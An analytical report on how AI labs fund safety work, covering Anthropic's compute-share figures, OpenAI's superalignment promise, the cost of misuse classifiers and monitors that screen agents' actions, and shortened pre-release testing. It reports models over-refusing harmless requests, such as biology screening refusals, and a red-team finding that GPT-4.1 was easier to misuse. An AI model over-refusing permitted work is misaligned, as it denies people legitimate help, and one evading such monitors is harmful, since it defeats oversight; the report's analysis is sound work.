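A lab's safety spending figures depend heavily on how it classifies work that improves both safety and sales, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability, and therefore called its figures conservative.

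Suppose a lab uses 6 of its 100 units of research computing on work that helps only safety, 10 on work that helps safety and capabilities equally, and 84 on making models more capable. Safety's share is 6 percent under Anthropic's rule, 11 percent if the shared work is split evenly, and 16 percent if all the shared work counts as safety.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend a similarly strict approach for any agreement to slow AI development. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let a company relabel capability research as safety. Anthropic's rule makes relabelling harder, but a project that helps safety slightly more than capability could still count as safety, and Anthropic itself judges which projects those are.

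The week may not have been typical, either, and Anthropic chose which week to publish. Suppose safety uses 6 of every 100 units of a lab's research computing, or 6 percent. When the lab finishes a training run that took up 50 of the other 94 units, safety's share rises to 12 percent until the next run starts, without any extra safety work.

Journalists have reported a second figure from the same announcement, 12 percent, in two conflicting ways. Soni, Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* and Infobae describe it as safety's share of the computing used for research that AI carried out. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that such research made up 12 percent of all Anthropic's research computing. In that case, the figure would not measure safety work.

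Soni's version is more likely to be right because three outlets published it within about a day of the announcement, while the EconoTimes article came out five weeks later. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* also gives 6 to 12 percent for safety, depending on the type of research.

On that reading, safety's share of the research led by people must have been below 6 percent. For example, if AI agents used a quarter of the research computing, they would account for half of all safety computing, and safety's share of the remaining research computing would be only 4 percent. One possible reason for the lower share is that people still direct the largest training runs, which count as capability work.

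### Safety as a share of all computing

The same safety work is a smaller share of Anthropic's total computing bill. If the July week was typical, it used at most about $390 million worth of computing in the first half of 2026, or 4.4 percent of that bill.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs regularly publish how they divide all their computing, and that independent auditors check the figures. The paper illustrates the idea with a hypothetical lab, before and after it moves computing away from making its models more capable. The last row of the table is calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

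| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for harmful use | 4% | 11% |
| Research to make models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Other research as a share of all research | 6% | 37% |

In this example, other research grows less than threefold, but its share of research computing grows sixfold because the lab does much less capability research. A lab could therefore report a large improvement in Anthropic's measure after a fairly modest increase in safety work.

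Classifiers complicate the comparison further because they run whenever customers use a model, so a lab may count them as a cost of serving customers. Counting them as safety would double safety's initial share of the hypothetical lab's total computing from 4 to 8 percent.

### Safety work that needs few chips

Computing is a poor measure of work that people do mostly by thinking, writing and talking. Infobae reports that Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing than training a large model. Two labs could each employ 200 safety researchers, and the one whose researchers ran smaller experiments would report a lower share of computing used for safety.

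Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* covers four areas: security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Preventing model theft requires security engineers and guarded buildings, and persuading governments to pass safety laws requires lawyers and lobbyists. A lab could double its spending on security or policy without noticeably changing the share of its computing used for safety.

Anthropic publishes some figures on how it supervises its own AI agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were working on its main internal platform at any one time. Automatic monitors screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. Another monitor reviews records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand for further analysis. These figures cover the amount of checking but not its cost.

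Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, assesses the company against five goals. The first two are solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, promises "concrete proof of our progress".

Results matter more than budgets, but they are hard to trace back to spending. Amodei's list of AI's benefits includes more than 33,000 serious software flaws that security teams found with Claude's help. Finding these flaws makes software safer, but customers will also pay for this help, so the example doesn't show how much Anthropic would spend on safety work that earned nothing.

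### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 describes safety work as expensive and its returns as unclear. An earlier draft also warned that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and financial results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The company said it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. It also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. If Anthropic ran short of time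 in this way, a bigger safety budget would help only if it made testing faster or led the company to delay releases.

Such warnings are weak evidence of how a company behaves, because a company that warns investors about the cost of safety may still decide not to spend the money. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks.

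Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety. This may be because the prospectus was written for potential shareholders, which gave Anthropic reason to appear economical. When it published the 6 percent figure a month earlier, in September, it was addressing a public worried about AI and had reason to appear careful.

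Investors can't simply look up a company's safety budget in its accounts, because US accounting rules require companies to report total research and development spending but not the part spent on safety. The $390 million estimate leaves out salaries, which could be a large part of the cost at a company that had about 5,300 employees in September.

### Who could overrule Anthropic's managers

If shareholders wanted Anthropic to cut its safety budget to increase profits, they couldn't outvote the founders, who control a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote that share.

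Shareholders couldn't replace most of the board either, because Anthropic's independent Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider more than profit. This gives them a legal reason to refuse a cut to safety spending, but it doesn't specify how much to spend.

Anthropic's structure protects safety spending better from outside shareholders than from the company's own leaders, two of whom, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are also on the board. The Trust could replace the directors it elects, and a new board could replace the chief executive. But according to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

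The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules don't require the committee that nominates Anthropic's directors to be independent, and the company has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee.

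These protections should partly outlast the founders. Once most of them have left and the Class F share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of seats up for election each year. An investor who wanted a different policy would need years to change the board, but the same delay would make it harder to remove directors who neglected safety.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

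OpenAI made the most specific public promise about safety spending of any frontier lab. On 5 July 2023 it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to a new "superalignment" team, according to Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024). The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

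Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported, citing about six people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given the team the computing power it had promised and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked for comment.

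One person told Fortune that OpenAI had never made clear how it would provide the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year adding up to 20. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing a year, the team would have received 80 units over four years under the first reading and 20 under the second.

The phrase "secured to date" also tied the promise to the computing OpenAI had arranged by July 2023. If its computing had then tripled, OpenAI could have kept its 20 percent promise while giving the team less than 7 percent of the new total.

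The team may have received well below even 5 percent a year. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent but doesn't explain how the magazine arrived at that figure.

Anthropic's 6 percent covers safety work across its research, while OpenAI's figure covers one team studying the control of future systems. OpenAI had other people working on safety, so its total share was probably higher than the team's. The two figures therefore don't show that Anthropic spends at least three times the share on safety that OpenAI did.

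The refusals show that OpenAI's leaders gave other work priority, but not that they were short of money. Even a rich lab has limited chips, and adding more can take years. A superalignment experiment might have had to wait because OpenAI needed the chips to serve ChatGPT's users or to train a model before a competitor did. Leike's complaint about products fits both a need for revenue and a fear of falling behind.

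### Staff numbers and the other labs

The number of safety researchers would help fill the gaps left by data on computing shares, but public evidence about staff comes mostly from resignations. By late August 2024, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left OpenAI since Sutskever and Leike, including co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned in April. Losing so many experienced people in a few months probably weakened OpenAI's safety research, whatever happened to the budget.

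We can't tell from resignations whether a safety team is shrinking, because the company may have hired other people. Resignations also reflect the views of people who leave more than those of people who stay. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", Ghaffary reports. His accusation was about the whole industry, and we can't infer from one departure at a company of thousands what happened to its safety budget.

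On 16 September 2026, OpenAI promised to publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, and it released six that day. These reports could reveal the effects of poor safety work, but a lab that looks harder for bad behaviour will also find more of it, so a rise in reports might mean that OpenAI had increased its safety spending.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a figure comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent. Their finances are part of larger companies' accounts, so outsiders would struggle to see a change in total AI spending, let alone in safety spending. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that labs should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to ensure models are safe. That would help outsiders judge Meta's models but wouldn't necessarily reveal what the company spends on them.

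### Whether safety spending has followed revenue

The known computing shares are too few and too different to form a series.

| Lab and date | Share for safety | Share of what | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% promised | Computing secured by that date | OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Laptop Mag |
| OpenAI, by May 2024 | 1–2% reported | OpenAI's computing, on an unclear basis | daily.dev, summarising the New Yorker |
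| Anthropic, July 2026 | About 6% | Computing for AI research and development | Anthropic |

The gap between the share OpenAI promised the team and the share it reportedly received doesn't show that spending fell, because a promise doesn't measure spending. The team may have received about the same small amount the whole time it existed. Anthropic's measure was new in September 2026, so its single figure can't show a trend either.

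Anthropic's accounts show how much its safety computing would have had to grow to keep up with sales. The Los Angeles Times reports that the company's revenue rose almost fourteenfold, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion a year later. Its computing costs rose less than fourfold, from about $2.4 billion to $8.95 billion. Assuming research took the same share of the computing bill in both years, safety computing kept pace with revenue only if its share of research computing rose from about 1.6 percent to 6 percent. If that share was already 6 percent in 2025, safety computing grew less than fourfold, not the almost fourteenfold needed to match revenue.

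If safety spending grew more slowly than revenue, that wouldn't necessarily mean financial pressure had limited it. Anthropic's spending on safety computing could have nearly quadrupled in a year and still grown more slowly than its revenue. A safety budget can also grow while its percentage falls. If safety's share of research computing dropped from 6 to 4 percent while total research computing doubled, the lab would be using a third more computing for safety.

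Anthropic says it will keep publishing these measures. It also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company to verify its safety practices and monitor figures such as the computing share. The July figure dates from when Anthropic held more than $130 billion, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if money ran short. Better evidence would come from a quarter in which Anthropic risked missing analysts' forecasts, or from the years after 2027, when its computing payments rise steeply.

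Even then, the cause of a change could be hard to identify. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if labs agree to slow down together, so safety's share might rise because of an agreement rather than higher revenue. The company has also discussed reserving some computing for safety work. A fixed reserve would make a cut easier to notice, as long as the lab said exactly how much computing it would set aside each year, which OpenAI did not do in 2023.

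## What misuse safeguards cost to run

Labs pay for misuse safeguards, the checks meant to stop people using a deployed model to cause harm, for as long as they sell the model. These safeguards run during customers' conversations with the model, where they use computing power, can delay answers and sometimes block legitimate requests. Staff must investigate some of the alarms, and customers may leave if a lab restricts what they can do or keeps records of what they type. The computing cost has fallen steeply since 2025, so the risk of losing customers may now be a stronger financial reason to loosen safeguards than the cost of running them.

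### How classifiers add costs

Many safeguards rely on classifiers, models that flag prompts or answers that appear harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic built for Claude. One reads the customer's request. The other reads the answer as Claude writes it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

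Both classifiers are language models, so they need chips to run. Together they added 23.7 percent to the computing needed for inference (running a finished model to answer users). At that rate, a lab spending $10 billion a year on inference would pay another $2.37 billion. If it couldn't get more chips, it would have to serve about 19 percent fewer requests and would lose sales.

Checking an answer can also delay it, and long answers would seem very slow if a classifier had to read them in full before the customer saw any text. Anthropic's classifier avoids most of this wait by checking the text as it appears. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower checks in the background, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), so the customer gets a fast reply but may see something harmful before the system can intervene.

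Lowering a safeguard's threshold for blocking requests stops more dangerous requests but also blocks more legitimate ones by mistake (false refusals). Anthropic's first system raised refusals on its Claude.ai service by 0.38 percentage points. Dangerous requests are probably much rarer than that. Suppose customers send 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A system that stops all 100 and wrongly blocks 0.38 percent of the rest would block about 38,000 harmless requests, or 380 for every dangerous one.

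If staff spent five minutes reviewing each of those blocked requests, the lab would need about 400 full-time reviewers. Labs therefore use software to make most of these decisions and reserve human review for the most serious alarms. OpenAI gives staff 30 minutes to establish that an urgent alarm is false, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't. That rule covers training and testing inside the company, but it shows how alarms can take up the time of highly paid researchers and security staff.

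### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most requests are plainly harmless, so a lab can give every request a quick check and save the expensive check for those that look suspicious. Suppose the quick check costs 1 cent and the expensive one 3 cents. Giving 1,000 requests the expensive check costs $30. If the quick check clears 900 and flags the other 100 for the expensive check, the total is only $13. The quick check can also err toward flagging requests, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

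Anthropic tested a system with roughly these proportions in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The company first replaced its original pair of classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request, which worked better but cost 50 percent more to run. Two-stage checking, newer models and more efficient software then cut the running cost by a factor of 5.4.

Anthropic then reduced the extra computing further by using a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal calculations a model makes while it writes. The probe adds almost no computing because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. For one Google model, *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the system Anthropic eventually adopted, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious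 exchanges to a stronger check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1 percent. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests.

The table applies these figures to a $10 billion inference bill. The middle two rows are estimates, calculated by applying the reported cost changes to the original 23.7 percent.

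| Anthropic's system | Extra computing | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers (2025) | 23.7% | $2.37 billion |
| One classifier that reads both together | About 36% | $3.6 billion |
| Quick check, then an expensive one | About 7% | $660 million |
| Probe, then a stronger check (2026) | About 1% | $100 million |

The comparison is rough because the percentage depends on which model the system protects. A check that costs 1 cent adds 10 percent to an answer costing 10 cents, but 2 percent to one costing 50 cents. Anthropic calculated the 1 percent figure for Claude Opus 4, a large model, so the same check could add a larger percentage to the cost of a small one.

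Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If its misuse checks added 1 percent on average, they cost about $24 million. At the 2025 rate, they would have cost more than $500 million, more than the estimated value of all the computing it used for safety research in the same period.

Google has found similar savings. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write that checking every conversation with an equally capable model could double the cost of running a service. They built a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks and passes them to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only when the probe's result is uncertain. Together, the two made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The researchers gave the most weight to avoiding false alarms on ordinary requests when they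 set the thresholds. Google has since used their findings in Gemini's safeguards.

OpenAI's published figure is higher but older. In October 2025 it said that safety reasoning, in which a model works through a written policy before judging a request or answer, had used as much as 16 percent of total computing in some recent launches. If that total includes the safety reasoning, it added about 19 percent to the rest of the computing, not far below the figure for Anthropic's first system. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI also screens first with small, fast classifiers. It often begins a launch with strict rules and a lot of computing for checks, then adjusts the rules as it learns how people use the model.

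The total cost of safeguards may not fall when individual checks get cheaper, because labs keep adding new checks. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. Whenever outside customers let Astra use tools, a monitor watches for unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring carries a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

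### When customers leave

Suppose the lab with the $10 billion inference bill has $20 billion in sales and loses 1 percent of its customers to false refusals. If they are typical customers, it loses $200 million in sales and saves $100 million in computing, a net loss of $100 million. Checks that add 1 percent to its inference bill cost the same amount. The lab would have to lose almost a quarter of its customers before the lost business cost it as much as the checks that added 23.7 percent.

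An average refusal rate of 0.05 percent seems unlikely to drive many people away, but false refusals fall mostly on customers whose work resembles something dangerous. In one test, *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 percent. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of them, but none of the toxins either. A company that does this kind of screening could hardly rely on Sonnet 5, even if it rarely refuses other customers.

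Interruptions also matter more when an AI agent works through a long task, because there are more chances for one to occur and the customer may come back hours later to find the work unfinished. If each request had a 0.38 percent chance of a false refusal, independent of the others, a task with 100 requests would have a 32 percent chance of at least one. At 0.05 percent per request, the chance would be 5 percent.

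Anthropic made false alarms less disruptive when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 by having a less capable Claude model answer requests that the classifiers flag. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but customers still complained. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the biology classifiers "draconian" and noted that relatively few customers had adopted Fable 5. The model's high price may also have discouraged them.

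Anthropic also lost some business over data retention. It began keeping all prompts and answers from Fable 5 for 30 days, because it can't detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts if it deletes each conversation immediately. It could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model while its lawyers examined the policy. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* dates the reports to 10 June, within days of the launch.

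Many other companies, especially in regulated industries, also found the policy hard to accept. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement that Anthropic worked on with more than 100 customers. Customers will be able to store the records in their own cloud accounts, and automatic monitors will alert the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's. Anthropic won't charge for the service, but customers who store their own records must pay their cloud provider. The arrangement shifts some of the cost of storage and review away from Anthropic, although many customers had asked to do the review themselves because of rules on who may see their data.

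Some customers want their own AI agents monitored, so a well-designed safeguard can help a lab sell its models. Even then, the lab has a financial reason to design the safeguard around what customers will accept.

### The contrast in September 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and said its biology safeguards intervened 85 percent less often on harmless medical and basic biology questions than at Fable 5's launch. It also said users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The same day, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that extra checks on its forthcoming model could slow, pause or stop legitimate work. If a monitoring check stopped a task in ChatGPT, the user might have to review it before it continued, while a task that a business ran through OpenAI's API would end.

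Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* described Anthropic's announcement as commercially friendly and OpenAI's as more sober. Anthropic was about to publish its share prospectus, so it had an obvious reason to reassure customers. However, Anthropic's Fable had been on sale for nearly three months, while OpenAI's Astra hadn't launched. In June, Anthropic had also warned that its new safeguards would catch harmless requests, and promised to narrow the safeguards. OpenAI made much the same promise about Astra.

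The biology figure mostly reflects better targeting. It dates from 7 August, when Anthropic announced the change in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, which left plenty of room for improvement. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained the classifier on new examples and checked that it still caught harmful requests. Fable 5 continued to send work such as virology and drug design to a less capable model.

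Money may still have influenced the original decision to block so much. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. Accepting many false refusals let the company launch and start earning money from the model sooner, though its stated reason is the benefit to users. Blocking too much at first may make a release safer, but frustrated customers then press for looser rules.

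The 60 percent drop in cybersecurity interventions reflects both better targeting and looser rules. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, customers may now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write programs that exploit them. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times and the new ones intervene 40 times in the same amount of work. If 30 of the 60 interventions that no longer happen were for vulnerability searches, better targeting accounts for only the other 30. Anthropic doesn't separate the two effects, and it also describes the change as blocking 60 percent fewer "false positives", even though the old rules blocked some of that work intentionally.

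Allowing these searches could improve safety, since companies need to find flaws before they can fix them. They could also help attackers, and Anthropic doesn't publish an estimate of how the two effects compare. In its announcement, Anthropic presents the new safeguards, lower prices and better privacy as responses to customer feedback.

Anthropic's handling of data retention is the best evidence that a lab loosened safeguards for commercial reasons. Anthropic had argued that it needed to store conversations to detect sophisticated misuse. But its replacement system wasn't ready on 1 September, so it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention in the meantime. By its own reasoning, this reduced its ability to detect misuse by people using those customers' accounts. The customers themselves may be unlikely to misuse the models, but Anthropic has warned that criminals steal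 companies' login details.

Commercial pressure can lead a lab to make its safeguards either more precise or looser. A lab that fears losing biologists as customers has a reason to pay for a more precise classifier, but the quickest way to please them is to block less. Outsiders would need to know how many dangerous and harmless requests the safeguards blocked before and after each change to tell which the lab had done.

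### Evidence of a safeguard weakened to save money

The most convincing evidence that a lab weakened a safeguard to cut costs would be a test showing that it caught fewer dangerous requests from the same set after the change, along with internal messages or testimony showing that managers made the change for that reason. The case would be stronger if the change came during a chip shortage and the lab reversed it once it had enough chips. A fall in spending proves little by itself, since Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its safeguards from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent and reported that the new system worked better.

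A lapse at Anthropic shows why blocking and record-keeping both matter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on conversations with outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The contractors, about 50,000 people, held these conversations to rate and improve Claude's answers. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the records needed for later review.

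Neither The Next Web nor thezvi reports a financial motive, and thezvi treats the lapse as a mistake. Any saving from the lapse would also have been tiny compared with Anthropic's computing bill. If each of the 133 million exchanges cost 5 cents to run and classifiers added 23.7 percent to that, the classifiers would have cost about $1.6 million over eleven months.

The later review was an extreme case of following a cheap check with an expensive one. Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from authorised tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

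The Next Web also mentions that Anthropic loosened biology safeguards on one public model during 2026, but does not suggest that the company did so to save computing power. None of these accounts shows a lab weakening a safeguard to reduce its running costs. There is stronger evidence that Anthropic relaxed some limits to keep customers, because the company linked those changes to customer complaints.

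## Reported cases of shortened testing and loosened release rules

Labs can adjust safeguards after launching a model, but they must decide before launch how long to test it and what would make them hold it back. Employees, journalists and court witnesses have described cases of labs rushing tests, publishing safety reports late or relaxing their own release rules. These accounts are good evidence that labs rushed, but they provide much less evidence of why.

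### The week of tests before GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to check whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some of the safety team felt pressed to finish in time. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, according to the article, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

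A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests took one week. He called the timing "squeezed" but said a week was enough. He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. She promised more time for testing in future.

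Both sides therefore agree that testers had a week, but disagree about whether that was enough. The fallback plan made it easier to act on a bad result, because OpenAI could switch models without missing its date. It didn't protect against a problem that would take testers longer than a week to find. The internal advisers who reviewed the results also had little time. Staff had expected GPT-4o to pass, so they mostly worried that OpenAI might treat a more dangerous model the same way.

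OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators in different cities ready to start as soon as the model was finished, so it wasn't trying to save money on the tests. But the testers had too little time because the company's leaders had chosen the launch date. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. When Jan Leike resigned days after the launch, he complained about "shiny products", which also suggests that products came first. But none of these people linked the date to a fundraise or a sales target, and OpenAI could equally have wanted an early launch because of its rivals.

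### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests and fewer resources. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. One current tester told the newspaper, "It's reckless." According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some researchers thought OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

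Four days after the report, OpenAI published a revised Preparedness Framework. The company said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. It said it was building more automated tests and would continue to have experts investigate some models in depth.

More frequent updates could explain part of the drop. Suppose a lab tests a new model for 26 weeks, then releases five small updates after one week of testing each. The average falls from 26 weeks to about five, even though the lab has done more testing in total. A week of testing is reasonable if an update changes little, but several small updates can together produce a much more capable model. The staff's complaints about thoroughness and resources are therefore more worrying than the number of days.

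Financially, a lab has much more to gain from shortening tests than from making them cheaper. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, or about $1.1 billion a month. If a new model would raise sales by 10 percent, each month of delay would cost the company about $110 million in revenue, hundreds of times what it spent on preparing evaluators for GPT-4o.

That calculation shows that OpenAI had a financial incentive, but not that it acted on it. City AM attributes the shorter tests to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI, and *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* also mentions the company's wish to keep a competitive edge. Neither suggests that OpenAI was short of cash or had promised investors a release by a certain date.

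### Models released without a safety report

Labs usually publish a model card or system card, a document that describes what a model can do, how they tested it and what risks they found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, noted that Google had promised three times to be open about such tests. At the White House in July 2023, it pledged to publish a report with every major release more powerful than existing models. It made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

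Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". It published a six-page model card three weeks after the launch. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the company called any suggestion of a broken promise "inaccurate". Google considered the model a "preview" and planned a fuller report for the final version, although it was already offering the preview widely to American college students.

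Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have decided to withhold the results until it released the model to everyone. Google's statement fits the second explanation better, and in that case the company was slow to publish but didn't necessarily shorten its tests. Google did not answer Nolan and Kahn's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model.

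Google's advertising business was highly profitable, so a shortage of cash can't explain its haste. Bankston blamed a "competitive rush to dominate the field". Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, also thought companies felt more pressure than before to be first and best. Both were judging from outside Google, but its behaviour is what we would expect if rivalry makes even rich labs hurry.

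By contrast, Google said in *Gemini 2.5* that it was taking extra time for safety evaluations of Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that considers several hypotheses before answering, because the model was "defining the frontier". This explanation fits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, in which a team with a longer lead takes more precautions. However, Google had an obvious reason to tell customers that it was both ahead and careful.

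OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, its tool for writing long research reports, weeks after releasing the tool. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. But it also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had received a report.

SplxAI, a company paid to test AI systems by attacking them, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, according to CyberScoop. SplxAI benefits when people worry about untested models, but its result still shows why a model that isn't its developer's best may need a safety report. OpenAI's stated reason for not publishing one for GPT-4.1 concerned the model's abilities, not the cost of a report. It did publish a report for o3 and o4-mini, the more capable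 reasoning models it released the same month.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 has two danger levels, "High" and "Critical". A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A "Critical" model could open up entirely new routes, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. But OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

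OpenAI set four conditions for using this clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. Kahn and Nolan interpret the change as letting OpenAI consider releasing a model that poses a critical risk if a competitor already has a similar one, which goes further than OpenAI's announcement.

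The condition about overall risk could be weak. Suppose a rival's careless release raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1 percent to 5 percent. If OpenAI then loosens its safeguards, the chance rises to 5.5 percent, which it might consider a small increase. Three more labs could reason the same way and each add another half point, bringing the chance to 7 percent. Each of the four labs would have judged its own contribution small, but together they would have added half as much risk as the original release.

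The revision also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected because tests for a model's ability to spread disinformation would become voluntary. OpenAI said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as limiting the use of its models in political campaigns and investigating influence operations. Some experts praised the revision for making OpenAI's release policy clearer.

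OpenAI has publicly explained the clause in terms of rivals, without mentioning revenue. A company that needed sales could use the clause to avoid losing customers to a less careful competitor, but only after that competitor had released something dangerous. The clause would not help a lab that just wanted to launch before a funding round closed.

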